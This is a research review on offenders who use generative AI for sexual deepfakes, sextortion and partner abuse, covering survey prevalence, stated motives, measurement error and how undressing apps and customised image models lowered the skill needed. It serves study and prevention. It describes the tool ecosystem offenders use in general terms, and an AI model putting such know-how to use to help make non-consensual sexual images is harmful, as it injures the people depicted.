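# Offender studies and the features of generative AI that lead ordinary people to commit image-based abuse, sextortion and partner abuse

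## Personal-scale AI abuse and the idea of a capability threshold

Personal-scale AI abuse is the use of generative AI, software that produces images, video, speech or text on request, to humiliate, coerce or control a particular person. Its main forms are sexual deepfakes, sextortion and technology-facilitated partner abuse. Many offenders know their victim, have little technical skill and would not describe themselves as criminals. Researchers have studied image abuse for about a decade, through surveys, interviews and court files, and criminologists have studied ordinary lawbreaking for much longer. Their work bears on whether the tools' ease, price, speed, realism or anonymity turns people who would otherwise have done nothing into offenders.

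### The three offences

A sexual deepfake is a synthetic or altered sexual image or video of a real person who has not consented to it. In a composite example, a university student saves a holiday photograph from a classmate's public profile, runs it through an undressing app (a website, app or bot that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude) and sends the result to a group chat. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) dates the first public notice of the problem to 2017, when a Reddit user posted sexual imagery with female celebrities' faces placed on pornography actors' bodies. Free and paid tools for making deepfakes have spread since then.

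Sexual deepfakes are a form of image-based sexual abuse, which means creating, taking, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of a person without consent. Flynn and colleagues count creation, distribution and the threat of either, so making a fake is abuse even if the maker never shares it. Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow (2026), in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse*, refer to creation and dissemination together. The broader definition is more useful for studying who takes up a tool, because it counts people as soon as they make their first image.

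Sextortion is a threat to release sexual images of someone unless they pay, send more images or comply in some other way. In financial sextortion, the demand is for money. In one composite case, a man meets a stranger on a dating site, sends an intimate picture, and within an hour receives a demand for money to keep it private. How much a generative tool adds in such a case depends on whether the picture is real or fake.

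Technology-facilitated partner abuse is the use of phones, accounts, devices or software to monitor, threaten, impersonate or humiliate a current or former partner. A man who still knows his former wife's passwords might read her messages, follow her movements and write to her friends in her name. None of this requires generative AI, though he might also use it to fabricate a picture.

Image-based abuse, sextortion and partner abuse overlap. *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse* examined the cases of 18 people prosecuted in New Zealand between 2015 and 2018 for misusing intimate images of a current or former partner. The cases included threats, sextortion, covert filming and unauthorised searches of the victim's phone, all before consumer image generators existed.

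### What makes an offender ordinary

An ordinary offender is someone without specialist skill or a criminal organisation who abuses a particular person, often one they know. Criminology has an older, similar idea. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, contrast predatory offenders, who have few scruples and go looking for chances, with "mundane" offenders, who are basically law-abiding, have a conscience and a place in society to lose, and now and then pilfer at work, drive home drunk or make improper advances to a colleague. They call mundane offenders "ambivalently criminal people committing ambiguously criminal acts". Predatory offenders have settled any moral question before they reach the scene, whereas mundane offenders may drop the idea at the last moment if something in the situation makes the act harder to excuse.

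The label fits image abuse imperfectly, since Cornish and Clarke had in mind offences that many people regard as minor, and image abuse often harms victims severely. The cases are similar in that part of the public does not regard the act as clearly wrong. In a representative survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales, about a quarter accepted, or felt neutral about, viewing, sharing, creating or selling sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*.

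Offending is common too. In *Perpetration of image-based sexual abuse*, Powell, Scott and colleagues surveyed an online panel of 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 17.5% admitted that they had ever taken or created, shared, or threatened to share an intimate image without consent. (The paper's discussion gives "one in three", which its results do not support.) The rate was 22.3% among men and 13.1% among women. Among those who had taken or created an image, roughly four in five had most recently targeted a current partner (45.3%), a former partner (17.8%) or a friend (16.0%).

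These figures need some caution because the panel was not representative and only 9.5% of the people invited took part. Nearly half of those who admitted anything admitted all three kinds of behaviour, which looks high and may partly reflect careless clicking. But even if the true rate were half as large, there would be far too many offenders for them to be a specialist group. The survey also predates most of today's image generators, so any estimate of marginal risk, the extra harm a technology makes possible beyond what existing means allow, has to start from that high baseline.

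### Four ideas from criminology

Rational choice theory treats an offence as a decision in which the offender weighs effort and risk against reward. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) stress that this weighing is rough, and that people consider a few benefits and dangers at a time, mostly immediate ones, and neglect remote ones such as eventual punishment. A small change in effort at the moment of temptation can therefore affect the decision more than a large change in the maximum sentence. The calculation also differs by offence. Joyriders choose different cars from thieves who want spare parts, and a man who wants to make his friends laugh will look for different things in a tool than a man who wants to frighten his ex-wife.

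Felson and Clarke use evidence about suicide to answer sceptics of this approach, who argue that a determined person will find another way. Criminologists call this displacement. In 1958 domestic gas, which then contained carbon monoxide, accounted for 2,637 of the 5,298 suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers moved to less toxic gas and then to natural gas, and by 1977 gas accounted for 8. Felson and Clarke's yearly figures imply that suicides by other means rose by only about half as much as gas suicides fell, and the total dropped by about a quarter, to 3,944. Even such a strongly motivated act depended partly on how easily people could get the means.

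Routine activity theory concerns the circumstances of a crime rather than the offender's decision. Under this theory, a predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, meaning anyone whose presence would discourage the act, such as a neighbour, co-worker or police officer. Crime can therefore rise without any change in motives if targets multiply or guardians disappear. Photographs of ordinary people on public profiles are plentiful targets, and a person alone with a phone has few guardians nearby. Technology can also make crime harder. Felson and Clarke report that caller identification removed much of the opportunity for obscene telephone calls in the United States because callers could no longer easily hide who they were.

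A crime script is the ordered list of steps an offender must complete to commit a given offence. Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, borrowed the idea from cognitive science, where the standard example is a restaurant visit: enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay, leave. Earlier steps make later ones possible, so a script shows where an offence can fail, often well before any harm occurs. The New Zealand study used court files to build separate scripts for threats and sextortion, for taking images from a victim's phone, and for covert filming, because a measure that interrupts one may not prevent another.

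In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) argued that young delinquents mostly share the values of respectable society but free themselves from those values with excuses, a process called neutralisation. They identified five such excuses: denying responsibility, denying that anyone was harmed, denying that the person harmed counts as a victim, condemning their critics, and appealing to higher loyalties. They saw reason to think that people often make these excuses before the offence, not just afterwards, and that this makes the offence possible.

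Denial of injury is easy with sexual deepfakes because the maker can tell himself that the picture is not real. Flynn and colleagues note that the same reasoning was used to justify leaving such images out of the image-abuse laws of England and Wales until the reform of 2023. Distance also makes the act easier to excuse. Sykes and Matza observed that awareness of a victim weakens when she is physically absent, as she nearly always is when someone edits her photograph.

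Criminologists disagree about whether a situation can create a motive or only release one. Richard Wortley argued that prompts, social pressure, provocation and permissive settings can lead people to offend who would not otherwise have considered it. Cornish and Clarke replied that permissive settings mostly free people who were already receptive, though such a setting may be enough for a beginner. In both views, changing the setting changes how many people act. The disagreement matters more for prevention, because someone who already wants to offend is more likely to look for a substitute when a tool disappears.

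### The four steps a sexual deepfake used to need

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, set out what is in effect the script of a sexual deepfake. Historically, its maker had to:

1. get a capable tool, such as a specialised model or an undressing app;
2. get a picture of the target and upload it;
3. generate the fake in private;
4. distribute it separately, through a public channel.

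Each step took effort, but some took more than others. Getting a tool was the technical barrier. Getting a picture was rarely difficult for an ordinary offender, who typically had the victim among his contacts. The gap between generating an image and distributing it gave a person who was not fully committed a chance to reconsider. Image editing by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, later reduced the whole sequence to a single public request.

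Not every offender goes through all four steps. Someone who makes a fake but does not share it stops after the third. In sextortion, a threat replaces distribution, and an offender who has a genuine picture does not need a generator. The same is true of many abusive partners, who may already have intimate images on their phones.

### Uptake thresholds and the five features

If each step deters some people, some of them will go ahead when that step becomes easier. An uptake threshold is the level of a tool feature at which a new group of people starts to offend. As an invented example, suppose that of 1,000 people with some wish to make a fake, 5 would spend a weekend learning how, 40 would spend an hour and 200 would spend a minute. Cutting the work from two days to one might then change almost nothing, while cutting it from an hour to a minute would multiply the number of offenders by five.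 In real populations, offending may rise gradually instead of suddenly, and only evidence on offenders can show which happens.

AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous models, rely on capability thresholds, defined by what a model can do. An uptake threshold is based on how many people will use the model to do harm. A tool can cross an uptake threshold even if it does nothing that a skilled photo editor couldn't already do.

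Felson and Clarke point out that a shop which makes theft easy increases theft both by drawing in more thieves and by making each thief more efficient. Image tools can have both effects, so researchers cannot tell from a count of images alone whether there are more offenders or the same offenders are making more images each.

Five features of a tool could plausibly set such thresholds. Each needs to be defined so that a researcher can measure it while holding the others fixed.

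| Feature | Definition | A separate measure | Place in the offender's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | The skill and the number of steps that a usable result requires | Share of beginners who complete a harmless equivalent task unaided, however long they take | Effort |
| Price | The money a user must pay | Cost of the first usable result, and of each further one | Effort |
| Speed | The time from the decision to act to a finished image, or to its publication | Minutes that a practised user needs, so that inexperience does not blur the result | Effort, and time for second thoughts |
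| Realism | How readily viewers take the result for a genuine picture of the person | Share of viewers who judge it genuine in a blind comparison with real photographs | Reward |
| Anonymity | How hard it is for the victim, a platform or the police to connect the act with the offender | Share of incidents in which they identify the person responsible | Risk |

Ease and speed are the hardest features to separate, because beginners are slow. But paying another person to make a fake requires no skill and may take days, while a specialist's own software may be hard to master yet work in seconds. Realism is also complicated, because some offenders want a picture that will deceive strangers and others only want one that the victim's friends will recognise.

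Several features of a tool tend to change at once. A free app with a single button is also easy and quick to use, so if offending rises after its release, researchers cannot tell from the rise alone which feature was responsible. They can learn more when one feature changes and the others hardly do, as when a free tool starts charging or a new law raises the risk to offenders without changing the software. To study the effect of risk, researchers have to ask offenders what they believed as well as count how many the police traced, because a person who wrongly thinks he is untraceable will act as though he were.

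## Who makes sexual deepfakes and the reasons they give

Few researchers have managed to ask people why they make sexual deepfakes. The evidence consists of one set of interviews in Australia and a handful of surveys in which people report their own offences. These sources give a fair picture of offenders' stated reasons, but they are much weaker evidence of how many offenders there are, and weaker still of whether deepfake tools led anyone to offend.

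### Ten offenders in Australia

In June 2024 Flynn and colleagues interviewed 25 adults in Australia: 15 victims of sexual deepfakes and 10 people who had made, shared or threatened to share them. A recruitment company invited people in its database who had agreed to hear about research. Nobody recorded how many people it invited, but 33 came forward as eligible and 25 took part, for a small payment. The interviews were audio calls that lasted 48 minutes on average. Where possible the team matched interviewer and interviewee by gender, because in earlier work men who had harmed others had disclosed more to male interviewers.

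The ten offenders were eight men and two women aged 22 to 53, with an average age of nearly 37. All ten had made and shared images, and one had also threatened someone. Their methods needed little skill. One man searched the web, found a site and put a picture into it. Another used an undressing app, and a third relied on a friend who paid for several video tools.

Flynn and colleagues sorted the motives into four types: money, curiosity, a wish to cause harm and approval from friends. Only victims mentioned money. Four of them said strangers they had met online had threatened to release fakes unless they paid. Only offenders mentioned curiosity. Victims and offenders both described a wish to cause harm, always to a partner, a former partner or someone who had turned the offender down. Both also described approval from friends as a motive. One man made fake videos of male friends in sexual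 scenes for their stag parties and had some of the pictures printed on T-shirts. Another belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures of a member's former girlfriend.

Victims' and offenders' accounts probably differ partly because of who took part. Professional extortionists are unlikely to answer a market research invitation, and a victim cannot tell when the person who made her picture was curious about the software. The sample also leaves out people who make fakes and never share them.

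Several offenders remarked on how easy it had been to make the deepfakes. One, whom the researchers call Malik, was "really surprised at how easy it was" and found it "quite scary". This is the interviews' best evidence on the role of ease. The low effort explains why Malik finished, and perhaps why he might do it again, but it surprised him, so it can't be why he first tried.

Curiosity often led them to try, especially those over 35, who had grown up without such tools and still found them remarkable. One man described a buzz at discovering that he could make a deepfake. Another, who had also passed around real pictures of women as trophies, said that friends admired his fakes differently, wanting to know how he had made them. If both rewards depend on novelty, they should fade as more people learn that a fake takes no skill, while the rewards of getting a laugh or taking revenge should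 not. Nobody has yet repeated the interviews to test this.

### The reasons people give in a larger survey

Ten volunteers cannot show how common each motive is. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the largest survey to ask about motives for AI-made images, by Umbach, Henry and three co-authors. They questioned 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, about 2,400 in each, through a market research company's online panels. The questions described acts, and one asked how often, since turning 18, the respondent had posted, sent or shown a fake or digitally altered sexual image of another adult without that person's permission. In all, 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake.

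People who had made a sexual deepfake most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and people who had shared one most often said it was for fun or as a joke. Fewer said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation (22% of makers and 26% of sharers) or make money (12% and 20%). So the curiosity and search for approval that Flynn and colleagues heard about in their interviews also appear in a sample several hundred times larger. Unlike the interviewees, some offenders in the survey admitted to a financial motive.

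The targets were most often current or former sexual partners. Flynn and colleagues found fewer such cases in their interviews than they expected from earlier research, and they attribute this to how they recruited participants, not to a real difference between deepfakes and other image abuse. Surprisingly, 56% of sharers in the survey had shared a fake of a man and 41% a fake of a woman. Jokes among male friends, like the stag party videos, could partly explain the higher figure for men.

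Men, younger adults, people with a disability and non-white respondents were more likely to admit an offence, although the difference for non-white respondents disappeared in the United Kingdom once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. The 3.2% who admitted any offence amount to roughly 230 to 290 people, depending on how the researchers weighted the answers, and makers and sharers are smaller groups within that total. The 12% of makers who mentioned money may be a couple of dozen people.

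### Overlap with other image abuse

Seven of the ten Australian offenders had also abused real intimate images, for example by passing on pictures that a partner had sent in confidence. If most people who make deepfakes already abuse real images, the tools mainly give existing offenders another method rather than drawing in people who would not otherwise have offended.

The interviews cannot settle this question. Even if the ten people had been a random sample, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Flynn and colleagues also do not report whether the seven started with deepfakes or with real pictures.

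Umbach and Henry (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Over one in ten admitted to some form of image-based sexual abuse, and most of those admitted to more than one kind. The most common reason, for both men and women, was that they thought it was funny. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse*, also found that people who abuse altered images tend to do so in several ways.

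This evidence suggests that a typical deepfake offender has also committed other abuse. But three of the ten interviewees had used only fake images in their abuse. A rate of 3.2% implies hundreds of thousands or millions of adults, so if a similar proportion held among them, it would still be a large number of people. The overlap makes it more likely that the tools add to existing abuse than that they create most of it, but it doesn't rule out a substantial group of new offenders.

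### How the question changes the rate

The headline rate of 3.2% does not match the rates by country that Hedrih gives, which are 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. With samples of equal size, the plain average would be about 4.1%. The likeliest explanation is weighting. In an earlier survey of ten countries, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, weighted pooled results by each country's population. Doing the same here, with adult populations of roughly 54, 21 and 265 million, gives

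(54 × 6.1% + 21 × 3.5% + 265 × 2.6%) ÷ 340 ≈ 3.2%.

On that reading, more than three-fifths of the figure comes from the United States. Döring and Le (2026) quote 3.2% as the share of adults across the three countries, which is correct only when weighted this way. The figure for Britain is 6.1%. Sampling error is at most about one percentage point either way, so chance does not explain the gap between Britain and the United States, though differences between the panels might.

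Rates from separate surveys are harder to reconcile because the researchers were counting different things. In the survey of 6,109 people in which 17.5% admitted some kind of image abuse, around 8% said that they had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image, and over 14% said that someone had done this to them. The perpetration rate was 1.8% in the ten-country survey and 3.2% in the later three-country survey. These rates are not credible as a trend, because the abuse would have had to collapse while the tools improved and then partly recover.

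The 8% covers alteration by any method, including ordinary photo editing. The 1.8% from the ten-country survey, which YouGov ran with 16,693 adults in May and June 2023, covers only deepfake video. People who said they had abused altered images had to say whether the material was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. The survey left out those who were unsure and anyone who had used an undressing app to make a still picture, which is probably the most common thing an ordinary offender does.

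In the same survey, Umbach and colleagues asked about making deepfakes in two ways and got different estimates. They put one question only to the 28.1% of people who knew at least a little about "deepfake pornography", and counted everyone else as not having made a deepfake. By that measure, 0.6% of all respondents had made a deepfake of an ordinary person. When they instead reached the topic through questions about altered images and videos, 1.0% had made a deepfake. The two results are compatible, because the second question did not exclude celebrities and the margins of error overlap. However, a researcher who reported only one of them could be wrong by almost half.

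The three-country survey counted AI-made images of any kind. Another 1.4% of its respondents had committed abuse with images altered without AI, and 0.5% did not know whether AI was involved. Adding these to the 3.2% gives at most about 5% for all altered images, which is the fairest comparison with the earlier 8%. The figure is still lower, perhaps because the earlier survey stopped at age 64 and older people offend less.

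The trend is unclear even where the countries match. In the United States the rate was 2.6% in both surveys, although the later one covered still images as well as videos. The equal rates may not mean that American offending grew little, because the surveys used different companies' panels and the later answers may be older than their publication date. *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) reports attitudes from 7,231 people in the same three countries, almost certainly the later survey's sample. RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* lists all three researchers on a Google-funded project and dates it to 2024. If the survey belongs to that project, its respondents answered before Grok's image editing arrived on X.

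### Teenagers and young adults

For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the American child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. Two per cent (24 people) said they had used technology to make a deepfake nude of someone else. They gave reasons much like the adults', including sexual curiosity, pleasure, revenge and pressure from friends. One 14-year-old boy wanted revenge for bullying. Most had made images of girls or women (74%), while 62% had targeted an adult and 36% a minor. About 70% had downloaded their tool from their phone's app store. With only 24 people, each answer changes these percentages by about four points, and Thorn describes them as directional only.

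Thorn's survey reached one group that the Australian interviews missed, people who make sexual deepfakes but never share them. Of the 24, 27% had never shared what they made. In these cases there is no incident for a school or the police to learn of, and the victims often don't know that the deepfakes exist.

Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* gives a higher rate from a 2026 survey, in which 8% of teenagers had made AI sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). The full report (Common Sense Media, 2026) includes content showing a classmate, a fictional character or the teenager who made it, so many of the 8% may have had no victim.

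Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025. Boys scored higher than girls on seven kinds of use, including making images of peers without their permission. Of all respondents, 55.3% said they had used an undressing app at least once to make pictures of themselves. Steel found broadly similar use by girls and boys, but this doesn't show that girls make fake nudes of their classmates as often as boys do.

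Even the figure for pictures of oneself is hard to believe. Steel cites a review of earlier research in which 14.8% of young people had created a sexual image of themselves by any means. In Thorn's survey, 6% of teenagers said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, compared with 36.3% in Steel's.

Steel's sample probably contains some unreliable answers. The panel company showed the questionnaire to 9,098 parents, of whom 967 agreed to let their child take part. Of the 936 children who then agreed, 264 gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17, although their parents had put them forward as teenagers. Some of those may have been parents filling in the form themselves. Steel removed them, along with another 115 people who failed the checks or gave up, but with more than a quarter of people giving the wrong age group, the checks probably missed other unreliable answers. Steel also found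 no significant difference between teenagers who answered alone and those with a parent beside them, which is odd for questions about sexual images.

The highest rate for abuse of people the offender knows comes from Spain. *AI altered explicit imagery abuse* (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026) analysed an online survey of 1,210 people aged 16 to 29 from the summer of 2024. It found that 11.8% had used AI "or similar" to make fake sexual content of someone close to them, and 12.6% had shared such content. Men were more likely than women to have made it (14% against 10%). Although offenders are commonly pictured as schoolboys, the rate was only 6% at ages 16 to 19, against 15% at 20 to 24. Age, gender, education and sexual orientation together explained only about 6% of the variation between people, on the measure used.

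| Survey | Respondents | What the question counted | Share admitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues | 6,109 people aged 16 to 64, three countries | Making, sharing or threatening to share any digitally altered sexual image | About 8% |
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults, ten countries | The same acts, deepfake videos only | 1.8% |
| Umbach and Henry | The same ten countries | Any image-based sexual abuse, real or fake | Over 10% |
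| Three-country survey, from Hedrih | 7,231 adults | Making, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images | 3.2% |
| G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido | 1,210 people aged 16 to 29, Spain | Making a fake of someone close, with AI or similar | 11.8% |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, United States | Making a deepfake nude of someone else | 2% |
| Common Sense Media | Teenagers | Making any AI sexual content | 8% |
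| Steel | 557 people aged 13 to 17, United States | Using an undressing app on a picture of oneself | 55.3% |

### False answers

When an offence is rare, false admissions can distort survey results as much as the concealment researchers usually worry about. Some respondents click at random, misread the question or enter something outrageous for amusement, and a few of them will falsely answer "yes".

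Suppose that 2% of adults have really made a sexual deepfake, that all of them admit it, and that 1% of everyone else ticks "yes" by mistake. Among 10,000 respondents:

- 200 are offenders, and all 200 say yes;
- 9,800 are not, and 98 of them say yes;
- 298 people say yes, of whom 98, or 33%, have done nothing.

The survey reports a rate of 3.0% when the true rate is 2%, so a third of its self-declared offenders are not offenders. The same carelessness has little effect on the figure for a common offence. If the true rate were 17%, only about 5% of self-declared offenders would have answered falsely.

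In Thorn's survey of 1,200 young people, 24 said they had made sexual deepfakes. If 1% of respondents had carelessly and falsely said yes, they would account for about 12 of those 24.

The error also distorts the reported motives, because people who tick boxes at random do the same when asked about their reasons. If a third of self-declared sharers were careless and each had a 30% chance of choosing financial gain, they would add 10 percentage points to that motive's share. In the three-country survey, 20% of sharers chose financial gain. Careless answers inflate rare and lurid motives most and have less effect on popular ones, such as having fun.

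Careless answering could also produce some of the overlap between offences, since a respondent who says yes to everything appears to have committed every kind of abuse and to have been a victim as well. In the ten-country survey, men were more likely than women both to report making deepfake videos (1.5% against 0.6%) and to report being the subject of them (1.6% against 0.7%). Umbach and colleagues suggest that extortion of men, which leaves no trace on public websites, may explain why so many men report being victims. Inattentive answers from men may be another part of the explanation.

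Survey companies screen for careless responses. YouGov's checks on the ten-country survey included traps for automated responses, a filter for people who answered too fast and a manual reading of written answers. Such checks lower the rate of careless responses, but this offence is so rare that the rate would have to fall well below 1% for the problem to be small.

### Offenders who do not admit it

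Many real offenders also deny what they have done. Making or sharing such images is a crime in a growing number of places, and admitting it to a stranger is embarrassing even where it is legal. During the Australian interviews, the federal parliament was debating a new offence of sharing sexual deepfakes, which Flynn and colleagues think may have made people less willing to talk. People can also leave a survey once they see its subject, and in the ten-country survey they could answer "prefer not to say" to any question about their own conduct.

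*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) found that 22.6% of people in the ten countries surveyed had experienced some form of image-based abuse, about twice the share who admitted committing it. Some offenders may not have admitted what they did, but the gap could also exist because one offender can have several victims. The comparison is harder for deepfakes because many victims never learn that a fake exists. In the same survey, 2.2% of people reported being the subject of a deepfake video and 1.8% reported offending, but the true number of victims could be far larger.

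In Thorn's survey, 12% of young people knew someone who, while under 18, had made or shared deepfake nudes of minors. That is six times the share who admitted making a deepfake nude of anyone. Both figures could be true, because a whole year group may know the same boy, so asking young people about others doesn't establish how many make these images.

False admissions raise the measured rate and denials lower it, so the two errors can cancel in the total and still distort the other findings. In the example above, suppose that only half of the 200 offenders admit it. The survey then counts those 100 along with 98 careless respondents, which gives a rate of 2.0%. That rate is correct, but about half of the people whose motives, ages and targets the researchers go on to describe have never made a deepfake.

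### Why stated reasons are weak evidence of causes

Even honest offenders may not know why they did it, and they may prefer reasons that are easier to live with, such as "it was a joke" or "I was curious" rather than "I wanted to hurt her". The interviews contain many such rationalisations. One man described graphic fakes of his former partner as "art". Offenders also told Flynn and colleagues that AI had made it easy, which the researchers classed partly as a way of shifting blame. That remark could be evidence that ease matters, an excuse, or both, and the transcripts don't show which.

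How the question is asked also affects the answer. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido used two sets of questions about motive. In one, they asked people why they thought this kind of content gets made, which invites an opinion about others. In the other, they asked people about their own reasons, but for every form of technology-facilitated sexual violence they had committed, so an answer might refer to something other than a deepfake. The two broad patterns in these replies were seeking attention or flirting, and not having thought about the consequences. Thoughtlessness is what one would expect if quick, easy tools let people act on impulse, but people also claim it when they are in trouble.

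In the Reddit posts that Döring and Le discuss, offenders trade technical advice and write about how much they enjoy making the images. Pleasure features more in these posts, written with no researcher present, than in what people told an interviewer, though those who post are a self-selected group and probably keener than most.

People who are asked why they did something usually give a motive, such as wanting to play a cruel joke, and seldom mention the conditions that let them act on it, such as how easy, cheap and fast the tool was. This is why the survey answers do not mention price, and the omission does not show that price is unimportant.

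The largest gap in these studies is that they report reasons mainly from people who offended. If curiosity, grudges and the wish to amuse friends were just as common among people who made nothing, none of those motives would explain who offends. The three-country survey allows a rough comparison. In it, 18% of adults (29% of men and 8% of women) had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, and the reason they gave most often was curiosity. Viewers outnumbered people who had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake by more than five to one, so curiosity alone does not explain why some people went further.

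## Skill: from specialist software to a single upload

In 2017 a person who wanted to make a sexual deepfake had to install specialist software, collect a large set of pictures of the target's face and find a powerful computer. Now he can upload one photograph to a website. Many researchers think this fall in required skill did more than better images to open the abuse to ordinary people. They are probably right about offenders who target someone they know. But the evidence consists mostly of counts of posts, files and accounts, and very little of it follows individual people.

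### Photo editing and face swapping

People pasted women's faces onto pornographic pictures long before 2017, and makers of deepfakes later used that history as an excuse. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) quotes a member of MrDeepFakes, a sexual deepfake site that ran from 2018 to 2025, who wrote that people had done this to still pictures for decades and that the pictures now moved. Nobody knows how many people made such edits. Making a crude edit took little practice, but making it convincing took a lot.

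The software that gave deepfakes their name replaces a face in a video automatically, once the user has trained it on many pictures of the new face. Its early users gathered on a Reddit forum, r/deepfakes, in December 2017. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that the forum had over 90,000 subscribers, but most of them probably came to watch. In an incomplete archive of the forum's two months, Timmerman and colleagues found about 1,500 accounts that had posted. Technical problems were the subject of 49% of the threads. After Reddit banned the forum, MrDeepFakes became the main meeting place, and technical help was the largest topic there too, with 42% of threads and 60% of comments. Users would not have needed so much help if the software had been easy to use. In 2020 and 2021 the new forum received about 725 posts a month, less than a tenth of the Reddit forum's peak.

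The need for so many pictures also limited whom people could target. Members of MrDeepFakes shared ready-made sets of face pictures for 455 people, all of them public figures. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that by November 2023 the site held about 43,000 videos from 1,880 uploaders, 657 of whom had supplied over 95% of the videos. The forum had about 611,000 accounts. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often in the videos, 95.3% were women, and most were actors or musicians. The site's rules allowed only videos of celebrities, but 14% of the 1,942 were well below its threshold of fame.

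In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) tested what beginners could do with tools from this period. They gave students two hours to make a short, harmless video of a member of the research team saying a set sentence. With a free choice of tool, 9 of 39 students produced both the false picture and the false voice. When 29 of them came back and received tools and tutorials, 17 succeeded. Practice may account for part of that rise, and the students who dropped out may have been the weaker ones, but many beginners had evidently got stuck on finding a tool and making it run. All the students had taken at least one computing or media course, so the general public would probably have done worse. A panel of five people judged every finished video to be fake.

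### Customised open models

From 2022, companies released image generators that anyone could download and run at home, outside the developer's control. A user can adapt one to depict a particular person by training a small add-on model on pictures of her. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that this can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer. The study found 34,439 models on one hosting site that their makers had labelled as depicting a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of about 2,000 models of identifiable people that it examined more closely, 96% depicted women. The site barred sexual depictions of real people and few uploaders mentioned nudity openly, so nobody knows how many of the models were used to make sexual fakes.

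Only 2,804 people had uploaded the celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. There were more than 5,000 downloads for every uploader. One person may download hundreds of files, so downloads overstate the number of users, but the ratio still means that someone with the skill to adapt a model did it once and many others used the result. Those others still had to install a generator and learn to use it, so the shared models probably helped hobbyists more than someone with a sudden grudge.

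### One photograph and no software

Undressing apps removed the remaining work. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, count more than 200 such services, which need no technical knowledge and return a result within minutes. Researchers who studied 20 such websites in August 2024 wrote for USENIX, a computing association, that a convincing deepfake "used to take expertise". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), reviewing an earlier report, puts the audience for sites that supply synthetic intimate images at tens of millions of visitors. According to *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a chat room in South Korea with over 220,000 participants had an automated account that returned a fake within seconds of receiving a photograph.

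The targets have probably changed too, though by how much is uncertain. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people on a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026, and 55.8% of them depicted people who were not celebrities. The paper contrasts this with 4.7% in earlier research, but that figure seems to be the share of people on MrDeepFakes who were not women. A better comparison is the 14% who fell below that site's threshold of fame. The 4chan board also had no rule against fakes of private individuals. The software used to classify the images, which agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 test images, may have mistaken some minor celebrities for ordinary people.

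| Method | What the maker needs | Pictures of the target | What researchers know about users | Usual targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual photo editing (before 2017 and since) | Practice with editing software | One | Nobody has counted them | Unknown |
| Face-swapping software (from late 2017) | Installation, troubleshooting and a powerful computer | A large set | 1,880 uploaders on the main site by late 2023 | Famous women |
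| Customised open models (from 2022) | A generator at home, and either a guide or a ready-made file | About 20 | 2,804 uploaders on one site by the end of 2024 | Mostly famous women |
| Undressing apps and similar services (briefly in 2019, widespread by 2023) | A phone or a web browser | One | Over 200 services, with no reliable count of users | Ordinary people as well as celebrities |

### Where beginners learn

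Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, compared 282,154 comments from one 4chan community with 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about AI-made sexual content, all from June to November 2025. On 4chan, three-quarters of requests for tools and files were about running generators independently, and 30% of the reactions to links to commercial undressing services were negative. People promoted those services on Reddit, where 3,683 posts and comments (4.7%) mentioned one and two-thirds of these included a referral link. One model was mentioned 1,049 times on 4chan and 18 times on Reddit.

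Medeiros and colleagues describe this as a division between more and less skilled users. They inferred skill from what people discussed rather than measuring it, and they suspect that automated accounts wrote some of the Reddit advertising. The division is still plausible, because someone who needs only one upload has little to discuss. For the same reason, researchers can learn a good deal from forum data about the skilled minority but not much about ordinary offenders.

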